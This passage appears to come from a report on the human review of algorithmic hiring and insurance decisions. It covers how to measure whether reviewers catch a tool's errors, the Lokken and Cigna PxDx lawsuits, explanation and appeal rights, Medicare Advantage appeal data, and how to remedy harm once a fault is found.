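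Before the invented employer fixes the career-gap penalty, 600 of its rejections are wrong and 7,400 are correct. If the recruiter overturns 20% of the wrong rejections, 120 suitable people advance and 480 stay rejected. If she also overturns 2% of the correct ones, 148 unsuitable people advance too.

| | Wrong rejections | Correct rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter overturns | 120 | 148 | 268 |
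| Rejection stands | 480 | 7,252 | 7,732 |
| Total | 600 | 7,400 | 8,000 |

The reviewer rarely overturns a correct rejection, but she sees about 12 times as many correct rejections as wrong ones, so more than half of her overrides are mistakes. The tool alone made 1,200 errors, including the 600 times it let an unsuitable person through. With her review the total is 1,228, which is slightly worse if every error counts equally.

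People and AI working together often seem to do worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which the combination did significantly worse. The losses came in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was better than the person to begin with. An organisation should therefore compare the reviewed system with both the tool alone and people alone.

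The recruiter's 120 corrections still outweigh her 148 mistakes if wrongly rejecting a suitable person is at least 1.23 times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one. Most people would probably say that it is, and the applicants certainly would. The employer should choose a ratio before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that makes its review look worthwhile.

### Why a low override rate proves little

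Managers usually look first at the *override rate*, the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, because they can read it straight from the log. In this example it is 268 out of 8,000, or about 3.4%. It depends on three things that the log doesn't contain. If *e* is the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *w* the wrongful override rate, then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

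Very different reviews can produce the same result:

| Situation | Wrong rejections | Caught | Correct rejections overturned | All overrides | Suitable people still rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter above | 600 | 120 | 148 | 268 | 480 |
| Better tool, attentive recruiter | 120 | 108 | 158 | 266 | 12 |
| Same tool, recruiter picks at random | 600 | 20 | 248 | 268 | 580 |

A regulator who saw only the override rates could not tell these three employers apart. A low rate may mean that the tool is good or that reviewers are not paying attention, and a minimum rate would only encourage them to overturn decisions at random.

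The rate is more useful for comparisons. If the employer assigns files to its recruiters at random, each gets roughly the same share of wrong rejections. If one recruiter overturns 5% of rejections and another 0.1%, they are applying different standards, and somebody should find out which is right. A sudden fall in the rate also deserves an explanation, particularly if it follows a new target rather than a better version of the tool.

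The employer can learn its wrongful override rate fairly easily, because the 148 unsuitable people turn up for interviews. It gets no such evidence about the 480 suitable people who stay rejected, so it has to look for them deliberately.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to estimate the detection rate is to put known errors in the queue. The employer's independent auditor prepares 50 applications from people experienced recruiters agree are suitable, and adds a recommendation to reject each one. She mixes them with the ordinary files over several weeks and counts how many the reviewing recruiter restores. If 10 are restored, the estimated detection rate is 20%.

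Fifty files is a small sample, so the observed 20% may differ from the true rate by chance. A standard method keeps every possible true rate *p* for which the observed 20% lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50). This gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%, which means the recruiter rescues between 67 and 198 of the 600 people wrongly rejected. With 200 planted errors and 40 caught, the interval would narrow to between 15% and 26%.

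The smaller test can show that the review catches far fewer than 80% of the errors, but not whether last month's training raised the detection rate from 20% to 28%.

The interval also accounts only for chance, and the choice of which errors to plant can matter more. Suppose 10 of the 50 planted files contain misread dates, and the recruiter catches eight. Another 10 have a career gap, and she catches two. She misses the remaining 30, where the applicant's strengths show only on a careful reading. If the real pile contains 30 misread dates, 150 career gaps and 420 of the harder cases, she would rescue about 54 of the 600 applicants, so her true detection rate would be 9% rather than 20%. The auditor should report the rate for each kind of error and weight the rates by how often each kind really occurs. The auditor can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, so the test can't give a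 detection rate for unknown ones.

A test can also overstate how well the reviewer catches real errors. Invented CVs may look slightly odd, and people who have spotted one tend to tell their colleagues. Planting errors also makes them more frequent, and therefore easier to catch. If the tool errs once in 100 files, planting 50 errors among 1,000 files raises the frequency to about one in 18. The auditor can reduce this problem by planting fewer errors over a longer period.

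In insurance, the auditor should plant correct refusals as well as wrong ones, to see how often physicians overturn the correct ones. An insurer doesn't interview the patients it approves, as an employer interviews applicants, so it doesn't get that chance to discover a mistaken approval.

### The objection to tests on real cases

Planting errors in a queue where real people are waiting can be wrong, depending on how the auditor does it. The easiest way would be to take 50 real applicants whom the tool recommended and change the recommendation to "reject". If the recruiter caught only 10 of these errors, the other 40 applicants would lose their interviews because of the test. They never agreed to that, and the employer could have learned the same thing without harming them.

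Planted cases must therefore be fictitious, or the organisation must stop them before they take effect. The auditor can build a fictitious application from old ones by changing names, employers and dates. The system has to identify it as fictitious without showing the reviewer, and keep it out of interview slots, the hiring figures and the data used to train the next version.

If the auditor alters the output on a real file instead, the system must stop the recruiter's decision from taking effect and send the applicant through the normal process with the original recommendation. Somebody should test this safeguard on fictitious files first, because real applicants would be rejected if it failed. Even a day's delay could interrupt care for a patient in the middle of treatment, so an insurer should use only fictitious or closed cases.

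Even if a test is harmless, reviewing 50 planted files at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours from real applicants, and the employer should add that time to the review budget. Recruiters should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. If one recruiter catches 10 out of 50, the result is better evidence about the review arrangement than about her. A manager who disciplined her for it would be relying on an estimate with a very wide margin of error, and might be blaming her for a workload that somebody else set.

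### Groups, second readers and logs

An overall detection rate of 20% can conceal a much lower rate for some applicants. The auditor can check this by planting matched pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year career gap, and sending each version to a different recruiter. Suppose recruiters restore 2 of 25 applications with the gap (8%) and 8 of 25 without it (32%). The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap (2% to 25% and 17% to 52%), so the employer should plant more pairs before it draws a conclusion.

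Catching errors at equal rates across groups wouldn't prove that the outcome was fair either. If the tool wrongly rejects 60% of suitable people with career gaps and 25% of suitable people without them, and the recruiter catches a fifth of the errors in both groups, 48% of the first group and 20% of the second will still be wrongly rejected. Checks by group also miss any group that nobody recorded.

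*Blind second review* can find errors that nobody planned. A second recruiter decides a random sample of files without knowing the tool's recommendation or the first recruiter's decision. The sample should include some accepted applications, as it should when recruiters judge before seeing the score. Among 400 of the 7,732 standing rejections, about 25 would be wrong. If the second recruiter detects 70% of wrong rejections and wrongly overrides 2% of correct ones, she would find 17 of the errors and raise seven or eight false alarms.

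Her disagreement is a reason to look again but doesn't prove a mistake, so a third person has to settle each case. Two recruiters with the same training may also share a prejudice, and neither can see a fact that isn't in the file. To find the woman who spent her career gap running her dead brother's business, the employer would have to talk to rejected applicants. Interviewing 50 of them, chosen at random, would turn up about three suitable people. That is expensive, but it is the only check here that doesn't depend on written records.

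Good records make all these checks easier. For each decision, the log should record the version of the tool, the output on the screen, which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, and any view she noted before she saw the output. Without this log, an organisation investigating a complaint two years later can't know what the reviewer had in front of her.

A log is better at ruling out a real review than at proving one. A recruiter who never opened a CV didn't review it, but one who had it open for ten minutes may have read it carefully or been away from her desk. Once she knows the time is logged, she can also leave files open on purpose.

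### The Lokken case

Both of the following lawsuits concern what insurers' physicians actually did when they refused to pay. The most worrying allegation in the Lokken case concerns a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents showed that the company set this target for 2023, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

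For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgment. If it applied to the average across many patients, staff could keep one patient longer only by discharging others early. Either version would also make discharge dates poor evidence of the tool's accuracy, because when staff have to match discharges to its predictions, the predictions will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave.

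UnitedHealth Group supports its denial that the tool makes coverage decisions with written declarations from two people. It adds in its brief that new medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, and that care coordinators haven't used the tool in advance-approval reviews since May 2023. The declarations are evidence, but they come from the company's side and the plaintiffs haven't yet tested them at trial. They describe how the review is supposed to work but don't give the share of wrong refusals that physicians catch.

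The order of March 2026 doesn't settle the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expressly left for later whether nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions. It did decide what evidence the plaintiffs may see. Besides naming the designers and the members of the AI Review Board, the insurer must hand over:

- documents on the tool's aims and expected benefits, including whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions
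- the AI Review Board's documents on its oversight of the tool
- performance, pay and disciplinary documents for care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017
- any projected savings on care after hospital.

The third item could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for the company's internal investigations into its use of AI, which might have shown whether anyone there had raised the same concerns.

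The order also cites a 2024 US Senate subcommittee report, which the court says confirmed that the insurer's refusal rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the increase. naviHealth took over managing that care in July 2019, the same month the insurer says it started using the tool, so staff and procedures may have changed too. The widely quoted "90% error rate" of nH Predict doesn't show causation either, because it is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed.

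*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. Fact-gathering is due to end in March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027.

### Cigna's PxDx

The dispute over the insurer Cigna began with *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), which reported on internal company documents about a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and a former company doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

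The documents also attributed roughly 60,000 refusals in one month to a single medical director. This total is revealing even without the 1.2-second figure, because if she worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds for each refusal. An outsider can calculate this limit for any reviewer whose monthly total is known, and it applies however diligent the reviewer is.

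The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a California lawsuit, built on this reporting. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarises its case, they allege that Cigna promised that physicians would make the decisions but refused claims in batches, with "only superficial rubber-stamping". They argue that this breached Cigna's duty to act in its members' interests and broke a California law that requires licensed physicians to decide whether care is medically necessary.

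Cigna replies in the same document that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the plaintiffs' claims even if true. It describes PxDx as a way to pay covered claims faster. The system picks out claims whose diagnosis codes don't meet Cigna's coverage policy for the procedure and sends them to a medical director for "review and sign-off". The director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

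Cigna has a point about time, since checking whether a code appears on a list needn't take ten minutes and may be enough if the list settles the question. But the company's description doesn't mention the patient's medical record. A director who sees only codes can notice that the system has misapplied the policy, but not that the patient needed the test for a reason the code leaves out. Cigna says its directors can and would reverse a refusal if someone supplied that information on appeal, but this leaves the patient to find the error.

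The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) decided only which claims could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the court has not found that any of this happened. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let three of the six plaintiffs pursue the claim that Cigna breached its duty to members, and let two of them pursue the claim under California law.

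In that ruling, the judge concluded that the plaintiffs had adequately pleaded a breach, which they still have to prove. Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge* makes the ruling easy to mistake for a verdict, because it summarises him as having found that the plan's administrator abused its discretion. Courthouse News quotes similarly strong words from him about a medical director who "pushes the button", but makes clear that he was deciding whether the breach had been adequately pleaded.

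The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August. According to Hoff (2026), the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members, and argued that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case. Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs would reply by 15 March.

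Cigna has already indicated that its main objection will be that each claim was refused for its own reasons under its own policy. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna refused them all through one common process. The logs could help settle this, because 300,000 individual reviews should have left more varied records than batch refusals would.

| | Lokken | Cigna PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | nH Predict replaced physicians' decisions, and staff had to keep stays within 1% of its projection | Physicians refused claims in batches, at 1.2 seconds each |
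| Company's answer | Only physicians refuse care, and they don't rely on the tool | The time is inaccurate, and directors review each claim against a coverage policy |
| Evidence in public | Declarations from the company's side, a Senate report on refusal rates, press accounts of internal documents | Press accounts of internal documents, Cigna's own description of the process |
| Court's finding on the facts | None yet | None yet |

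None of this evidence shows how often the insurers' physicians catch wrongful refusals. Either insurer could measure this fairly cheaply by taking 50 closed requests that independent physicians agree it should have approved and presenting them to its own physicians as proposed refusals. If they caught 45, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. This would be much better evidence than a declaration that the company's physicians use their judgment. The result would apply only to the physicians and procedures tested, so it couldn't show how anyone reviewed Lokken's case in 2022.

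## Giving the affected person notice, reasons and an appeal

An insurer that tests its physicians on 50 closed requests learns roughly how many wrong refusals they miss, but not which patients were wrongly refused. Often only the patient could tell the insurer, because he knows facts that aren't in the file the physician sees, such as that he lives alone up two flights of stairs or that his therapist changed her mind last week.

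The patient knows his own circumstances but not which of them the insurer considered, so he can't tell whether the refusal rests on a mistake or on a judgment he merely dislikes. To challenge it, he has to know that a system influenced the decision, what it relied on and how long he has to object. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision must then be able to change it. An organisation can formally offer all of this and still give him no real chance of getting the decision changed.

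### Notice that a system was used

The hypothetical employer can tell applicants about its screening tool before they apply, when it rejects them, or both. If the woman with the two-year career gap learns about the tool beforehand, she can add a sentence to her application about running her dead brother's business, when the explanation might still help. Telling her again in the rejection email lets her know that the tool affected her own application.

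A line in a privacy policy that the employer "may use automated tools to support recruitment" is not useful notice, because everyone gets the same line whether or not a tool influenced their result. A useful notice is only slightly longer. It could tell an applicant that a screening tool recommended rejecting her application, that a recruiter agreed, and that she can ask a named person to reconsider by replying before a given date.

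Applicants ranked too low for anyone to read their applications should also get this message, as should people who receive only part of what they asked for. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that 27% of refusals in 2024 were partial.

The GDPR already requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions with serious effects. For most high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act will also require deployers to inform people when a system only assists a decision about them. An employer would therefore still have to inform a job applicant if a recruiter approved the system's recommendation.

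### Reasons a person can answer

The reasons in a rejection letter are specific enough if the applicant can name a fact that would change the result if the employer had it wrong. "Other candidates matched our requirements more closely" is true of almost everyone an employer turns down, so it gives the applicant nothing to reply to. Telling a patient that a treatment is "not medically necessary" has the same problem.

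She needs the data as well as the reasons. She could see from a copy of her details as the tool recorded them whether the CV reader had misread a date, but not whether the tool had penalised a gap it recorded correctly. The clearest way to show her that is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if one fact had been different. The employer can run her application again without the gap and tell her whether it would have passed.

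An employer can also give a counterfactual that is true but useless to the applicant. If it tells her that ten more years' experience would have got her an interview, she still won't know about the penalty. The employer should therefore report the facts that made the most difference to her score, including any she might dispute or explain. These must be the facts that actually counted, because a recruiter who saw only a score can easily think of a respectable reason afterwards.

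Employers may worry that applicants will use such letters to learn how to fool the tool. That worry is reasonable for claims nobody checks, such as a self-reported skill, but it is a weak reason to hide the career-gap penalty, which the employer ought to remove anyway.

### Two European rights to an explanation

A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated credit check, had assessed her as unable to afford it. She asked how the check worked. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't told her enough, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, declined to do so. Her challenge reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

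The court ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR's right of access entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand the explanation, so a formula or a description of every step in the calculation isn't enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough.

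Companies often object to such requests by citing trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. The ruling also makes the objection less useful, since an applicant doesn't need the source code to learn whether her career gap counted against her.

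The right to an explanation applies to the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so an employer whose recruiters genuinely review each file can argue that it doesn't owe one. The person has to ask for the explanation, and the organisation normally has a month to reply, or up to three months for complex requests. An explanation that reveals a mistake doesn't by itself oblige anyone to correct the decision.

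Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about her on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require the decision to be solely automated, so an applicant could use it even if a recruiter had read her file.

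The article covers only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Recruitment is on the list, but a private insurer's decisions about an existing member's claims generally aren't. The duty falls on the deployer, which may have to get the answer from the vendor. The article sets no deadline for the reply and creates no right to an appeal.

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and Article 86 depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so an applicant probably can't count on it before December 2027. Lawyers could argue about whether it already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties.

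### Disputing a score under US credit law

The United States has no general equivalent. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that included a right to appeal, but it never took effect because the governor signed a replacement in May 2026. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes the replacement's requirements as more limited. Two rejected applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, argue that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that lets people see and dispute reports about them, already covers hiring scores.

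Their complaint is against Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for large employers. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), they allege that it rates each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before a human looks at them. They say nobody told them about these reports, asked their permission or gave them a way to dispute the contents.

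Eightfold denies being a reporting agency. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company describes itself in its motion to dismiss as a maker of software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide. A company spokesman denied that it scrapes social media, in a Reuters quote cited by Jacobs in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*.

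TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that a company doesn't become a reporting agency by selling a database, and that courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information. That seems the right question, though the answer could go against Eightfold if the company adds its own data or judgments. In 2024 the federal consumer finance regulator said that scores used for employment decisions are probably consumer reports, but the Trump administration later withdrew that guidance.

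The court hasn't decided the point. The case moved from a California state court to a federal one and was still at the pleading stage in April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reports that Eightfold's motion has been ready for a decision since 9 July. The judge cancelled an August hearing, choosing to decide from the written arguments, and had not ruled when the article appeared.

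If the plaintiffs win, employers will have duties of their own. According to Mondaq, an employer that uses a consumer report must give the applicant a copy and a chance to respond before rejecting her, and can't delegate that duty to the vendor. Employers already do this for background checks, but those usually follow a job offer and so concern few people. Applying the duty to the screening tool would extend it to everyone who applied. Because a ruling would interpret existing duties, it could also affect people whom employers have already rejected.

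Even then, the right to dispute might help some applicants more than others, because the law mainly covers whether information is accurate and complete. An applicant whose dates the tool misread could plainly ask for a correction, but the woman with the career gap couldn't say the gap was an error. She might argue that the record was incomplete without the reason for the gap, or that the score was misleading, but it isn't clear that she would succeed.

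### What an applicant without reasons has to do

The dispute over Thalamus Cortex shows how much work an applicant has to do when they can't get reasons. Cortex is software that helps US hospitals review applications for residency, the paid training that follows medical school. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the national application service, says programmes that use the service have had free access to Cortex since July 2025.

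A legal commentary on Mondaq retells WIRED's account of Chad Markey, a medical student with strong recommendations who received only rejections while similar classmates got interviews. His record listed a leave for "personal reasons", during which he was treated for a life-threatening illness. He suspected that software had marked him down for the leave. He asked what had happened and got no answer.

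Markey then made a data access request under New Hampshire's privacy law. He also studied the company's patents, used AI coding tools to rebuild the method they described, and ran it on 6,000 invented applicants. His version reportedly gave medically accurate descriptions of a leave far higher scores than "personal reasons".

The commentary goes too far in treating this as the explanation for his rejections. A company may never build what it patents, or may build it differently, and results from invented applicants can't show what any hospital saw in his file. Markey's work showed that his suspicion was plausible, but he still couldn't know whether it was true.

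Thalamus denies that its AI scored or ranked applicants in Markey's cycle. It promises "no automatic filtering, selection or rejection" on its website, and the AAMC also states that Thalamus doesn't use AI to score applications. The AAMC says Cortex extracts grades from transcripts and adjusts them so that programmes can compare medical schools, but also uses AI to read personal statements and assess certain characteristics, starting with interest in an academic career. Such an assessment could influence a busy programme director even if no software ranks anyone.

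An applicant would have trouble working out from Thalamus's own web pages whether its Cortex software uses AI. *Cortex Application Screening* describes software that uses AI to analyse transcripts, letters of recommendation and more. The company's AI page lists grade adjustment in Cortex among its uses of AI, but also lists Cortex as having no AI features currently in use. The pages may date from different months, and people disagree about what counts as AI, but an applicant with a deadline would still not know which description to rely on.

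Physicians at a national meeting had separately noticed applicants' grades changing on the Cortex screen. The commentary paraphrases the company's chief executive as telling WIRED that the display got stuck when users clicked too fast. If that is right, the stored grades were correct but some reviewers saw wrong ones. No applicant could have detected this from her own transcript. Sending each applicant a copy of what the programme saw about her would let thousands of people check their own grades, and would have shown Markey whether his leave appeared there.

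### A deadline she can meet

The organisation chooses how long the affected person has to appeal, when that period starts and what happens to her in the meantime. A short period can be fair, since a patient may want a decision within days, but not if she has to use it up waiting for the information she needs.

Medicare's rules for ending coverage of nursing facility care come close to this. The patient should get at least two days' notice, and must request a fast appeal by noon on the day before coverage stops. The detailed explanation comes only after the patient appeals, so a sick person has about a day to object to reasons he hasn't seen. It is therefore sensible to appeal before knowing the reasons.

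An employer in the EU could unintentionally create the same problem. If it allows 14 days for appeals but takes the full month that the GDPR allows to explain its decision, every applicant who waits for the explanation will miss the deadline. The appeal period should start when the applicant receives the reasons. The employer should also accept a late appeal from someone who was ill or whose rejection email went to a junk folder.

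The organisation needs its own deadline for deciding an appeal, because a successful appeal does little for a job applicant once the employer has filled the job. The employer could hold back a few interview slots until appeals are decided. An insurer can keep paying for care that has already begun, but a patient waiting to start care is harder to protect. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial refusal delayed care after hospital by an average of five to six days. Many patients also face a daily charge for their hospital bed while they wait.

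### Somebody new with the power to reverse

The appeal can go to a colleague of the first reviewer, someone more senior, or an outsider. A colleague is fast and cheap but works under the same targets as the first reviewer. An outsider has no stake in the first decision but may take longer and know less about the job or treatment.

Whoever reviews the appeal should not have taken part in the first decision. She should read what the applicant has sent before she looks at the tool's output, and her decision should take effect without anyone else's approval. An appeal is meaningless if she may only rerun the tool, or only check that the recruiter followed the procedure, which the recruiter probably did.

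At the invented employer, the head of recruitment shouldn't hear appeals herself, because many will be objections to her own cut-off. But she needs to know the outcome of each appeal and the reason for it. If she learns that an applicant won but not that the tool had penalised a career gap, the next applicant with a gap will have to appeal too.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage provides some of the best public data on appeals. In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval, or 7.7% of the total. KFF found that people appealed 11.5% of the refusals and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals people appealed. The share appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, but people did not appeal about 3.6 million of the refusals in 2024.

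The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked more closely at care after a hospital stay, using requests from June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers. Together these insurers have about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

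| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

For every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility, insurers refused 120. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of those refusals and won all but one. The other 98 stood because no one appealed them.

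naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary in the Lokken case, handled half of all the nursing-facility requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

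HHS OIG has fair grounds to conclude that some patients were initially refused necessary care, and to worry about the refusals nobody appealed. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, goes further and treats the 97% as how often the contractors' "algorithm or AI tools get the decision wrong". The figures can't support that, because they cover only refusals that somebody appealed and don't separate those that involved an algorithm from those that didn't.

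### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The *reversal rate* is the share of appealed decisions that the organisation overturns. In the invented hiring case, 7,732 rejections stand after the recruiter's review, and 480 of them are wrong. Suppose ten of those 480 people appeal and win, and two unsuitable applicants appeal and lose. The reversal rate is 10 out of 12, or 83%, while the error rate among the rejections is 480 out of 7,732, or about 6%. The other 470 people remain wrongly rejected, but because they did not appeal, their number does not affect the reversal rate.

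| Situation | Wrong rejections | Appeals won | Appeals lost | Reversal rate | Error rate | Still wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 480 | 10 | 2 | 83% | 6% | 470 |
| Much better review | 48 | 10 | 2 | 83% | 0.6% | 38 |
| Same review, clear notice to everyone | 480 | 240 | 725 | 25% | 6% | 240 |

In the last row, the employer explains to every applicant how to appeal. Half of the suitable applicants and a tenth of the unsuitable ones appeal, and the reviewer decides every case correctly. The reversal rate falls from 83% to 25%, even though 230 more suitable applicants win their appeals. A manager whose bonus depended on a low reversal rate could lower it this way, but it would be easier to refuse more appeals.

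Differences in who appeals may explain part of the contrast in the Medicare figures. Appeals over a nursing facility succeeded more than twice as often as appeals over a long-term care hospital, but the shares of all refusals that insurers reversed were much closer, at 17% for nursing facilities and 13% for long-term care hospitals. Patients who were refused a stay in a long-term care hospital appealed twice as often, so perhaps more of them appealed with doubtful cases.

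A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. It also suggests that insurers may reverse refusals to protect a plan's star rating, its public quality score. If the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the rating. When few people appeal, an insurer may find it cheaper to grant every appeal. A failed appeal can also leave a wrong refusal in place.

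Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal was rightly rejected, the nursing-facility data would be consistent with an error rate anywhere from 17% to 99%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. To narrow that range, someone has to review a random sample of the unappealed refusals.

### Reopening cases unasked

Appeals don't help people who never learn that a decision was made, or who are too ill, busy or discouraged to contest it. Better notice will bring in more appeals, but it can't help a patient who dies before the letter arrives. Appeals also miss faults that look reasonable in each letter and become visible only across hundreds of cases. For example, an applicant told that her career gap counted against her may well accept that as normal.

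The product owner should therefore reopen cases herself whenever she learns of a fault that probably affected others. She might learn of such a fault from a successful appeal, a planted error, an audit or a vendor's notice about a bad update. The career-gap penalty caused 150 of the original 600 wrong rejections. If the recruiter caught a fifth of those, 120 people are still rejected because of the penalty, and one successful appeal is enough to reveal the cause.

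The employer doesn't have to reread all 7,732 files, which would take nearly 1,300 hours. Once the vendor has removed the penalty, the employer can run the stored applications through the tool again and have recruiters read those that now pass. If 400 pass, including the 120 suitable applicants, that takes 67 hours, or about half an hour per suitable applicant. If the job has been filled, the employer shouldn't take it away from the person hired, but it can at least invite the applicant to apply for the next vacancy and make sure the old score isn't used.

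An insurer that reverses nearly every appeal against one type of refusal has a strong reason to reopen the refusals of that type that were never appealed. Those may have been better founded, so the insurer could start by having the physicians who hear its appeals review 100 of them, chosen at random. If the physicians would reverse 60, the insurer should reopen all of them, beginning with patients who can still benefit from treatment. It should also stop issuing refusals on those grounds.

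Refusals affecting some groups deserve a check even before any appeal succeeds. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. There may be a medical explanation for the difference, since nursing home residents already receive some care. But many of them would struggle to appeal, so a lack of complaints from them is poor evidence that the refusals were right.

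None of this is possible if the organisation has deleted the records. According to Mondaq, an employer can't disclose or correct scores once it has purged them. But under the GDPR, organisations mustn't keep personal data for longer than they need it. The head of recruitment should set a retention period that covers the appeals and at least one full audit of the tool, tell applicants how long it is, and delete the files when it ends.

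## Answering when someone has been harmed

An organisation that finds a serious fault in its tool should stop deleting files, even if its retention schedule allows it to delete them. The people harmed will need those files, and so will anyone investigating what happened. Preserving the files is one of seven steps in a proper response, and an organisation can stall at any of them.

### From discovery to repair

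Suppose an applicant to the invented employer wins her appeal, and the reviewer finds that the tool penalised her for a career gap. About 120 suitable people have lost their chance of an interview for the same reason. The head of recruitment should see the whole response through, although others will do much of the work.

| Step | Who does it | Where it tends to stall |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or limit the tool | Head of recruitment, the same day | There is no fallback, so stopping the tool would stop hiring |
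| Preserve the record | Head of recruitment and vendor | The repair overwrites the faulty version |
| Find the others affected | Vendor searches, independent auditor checks | The vendor's contract bars it from looking at applicants' data |
| Tell them | Head of recruitment, under her own name | Lawyers worry about admitting fault |
| Put the decisions right | Recruiters who took no part in the first decision | Somebody else now has the job |
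| Compensate | The employer, which can then claim from the vendor | Everyone waits for a lawsuit |
| Report | Compliance staff | Nobody is sure whether the event counts |

If the head of recruitment knows that the fault affects only applications with career gaps, she can send those to a recruiter and let the tool handle the rest. If she doesn't know how far the fault extends, she should stop the tool. The vendor should save a copy of the faulty version before repairing it, because otherwise nobody can later show whose scores the fault changed.

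Telling people about a mistake is probably the step that organisations fear most, because a letter admitting it may invite a claim. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010, *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*). There was no comparison hospital, so something else may have caused the fall, but disclosure at least didn't cause a surge in claims. Patients usually know that they have been ill, though, whereas most of the 120 applicants don't know that anything went wrong. The employer should write to them even though the letter could well increase claims.

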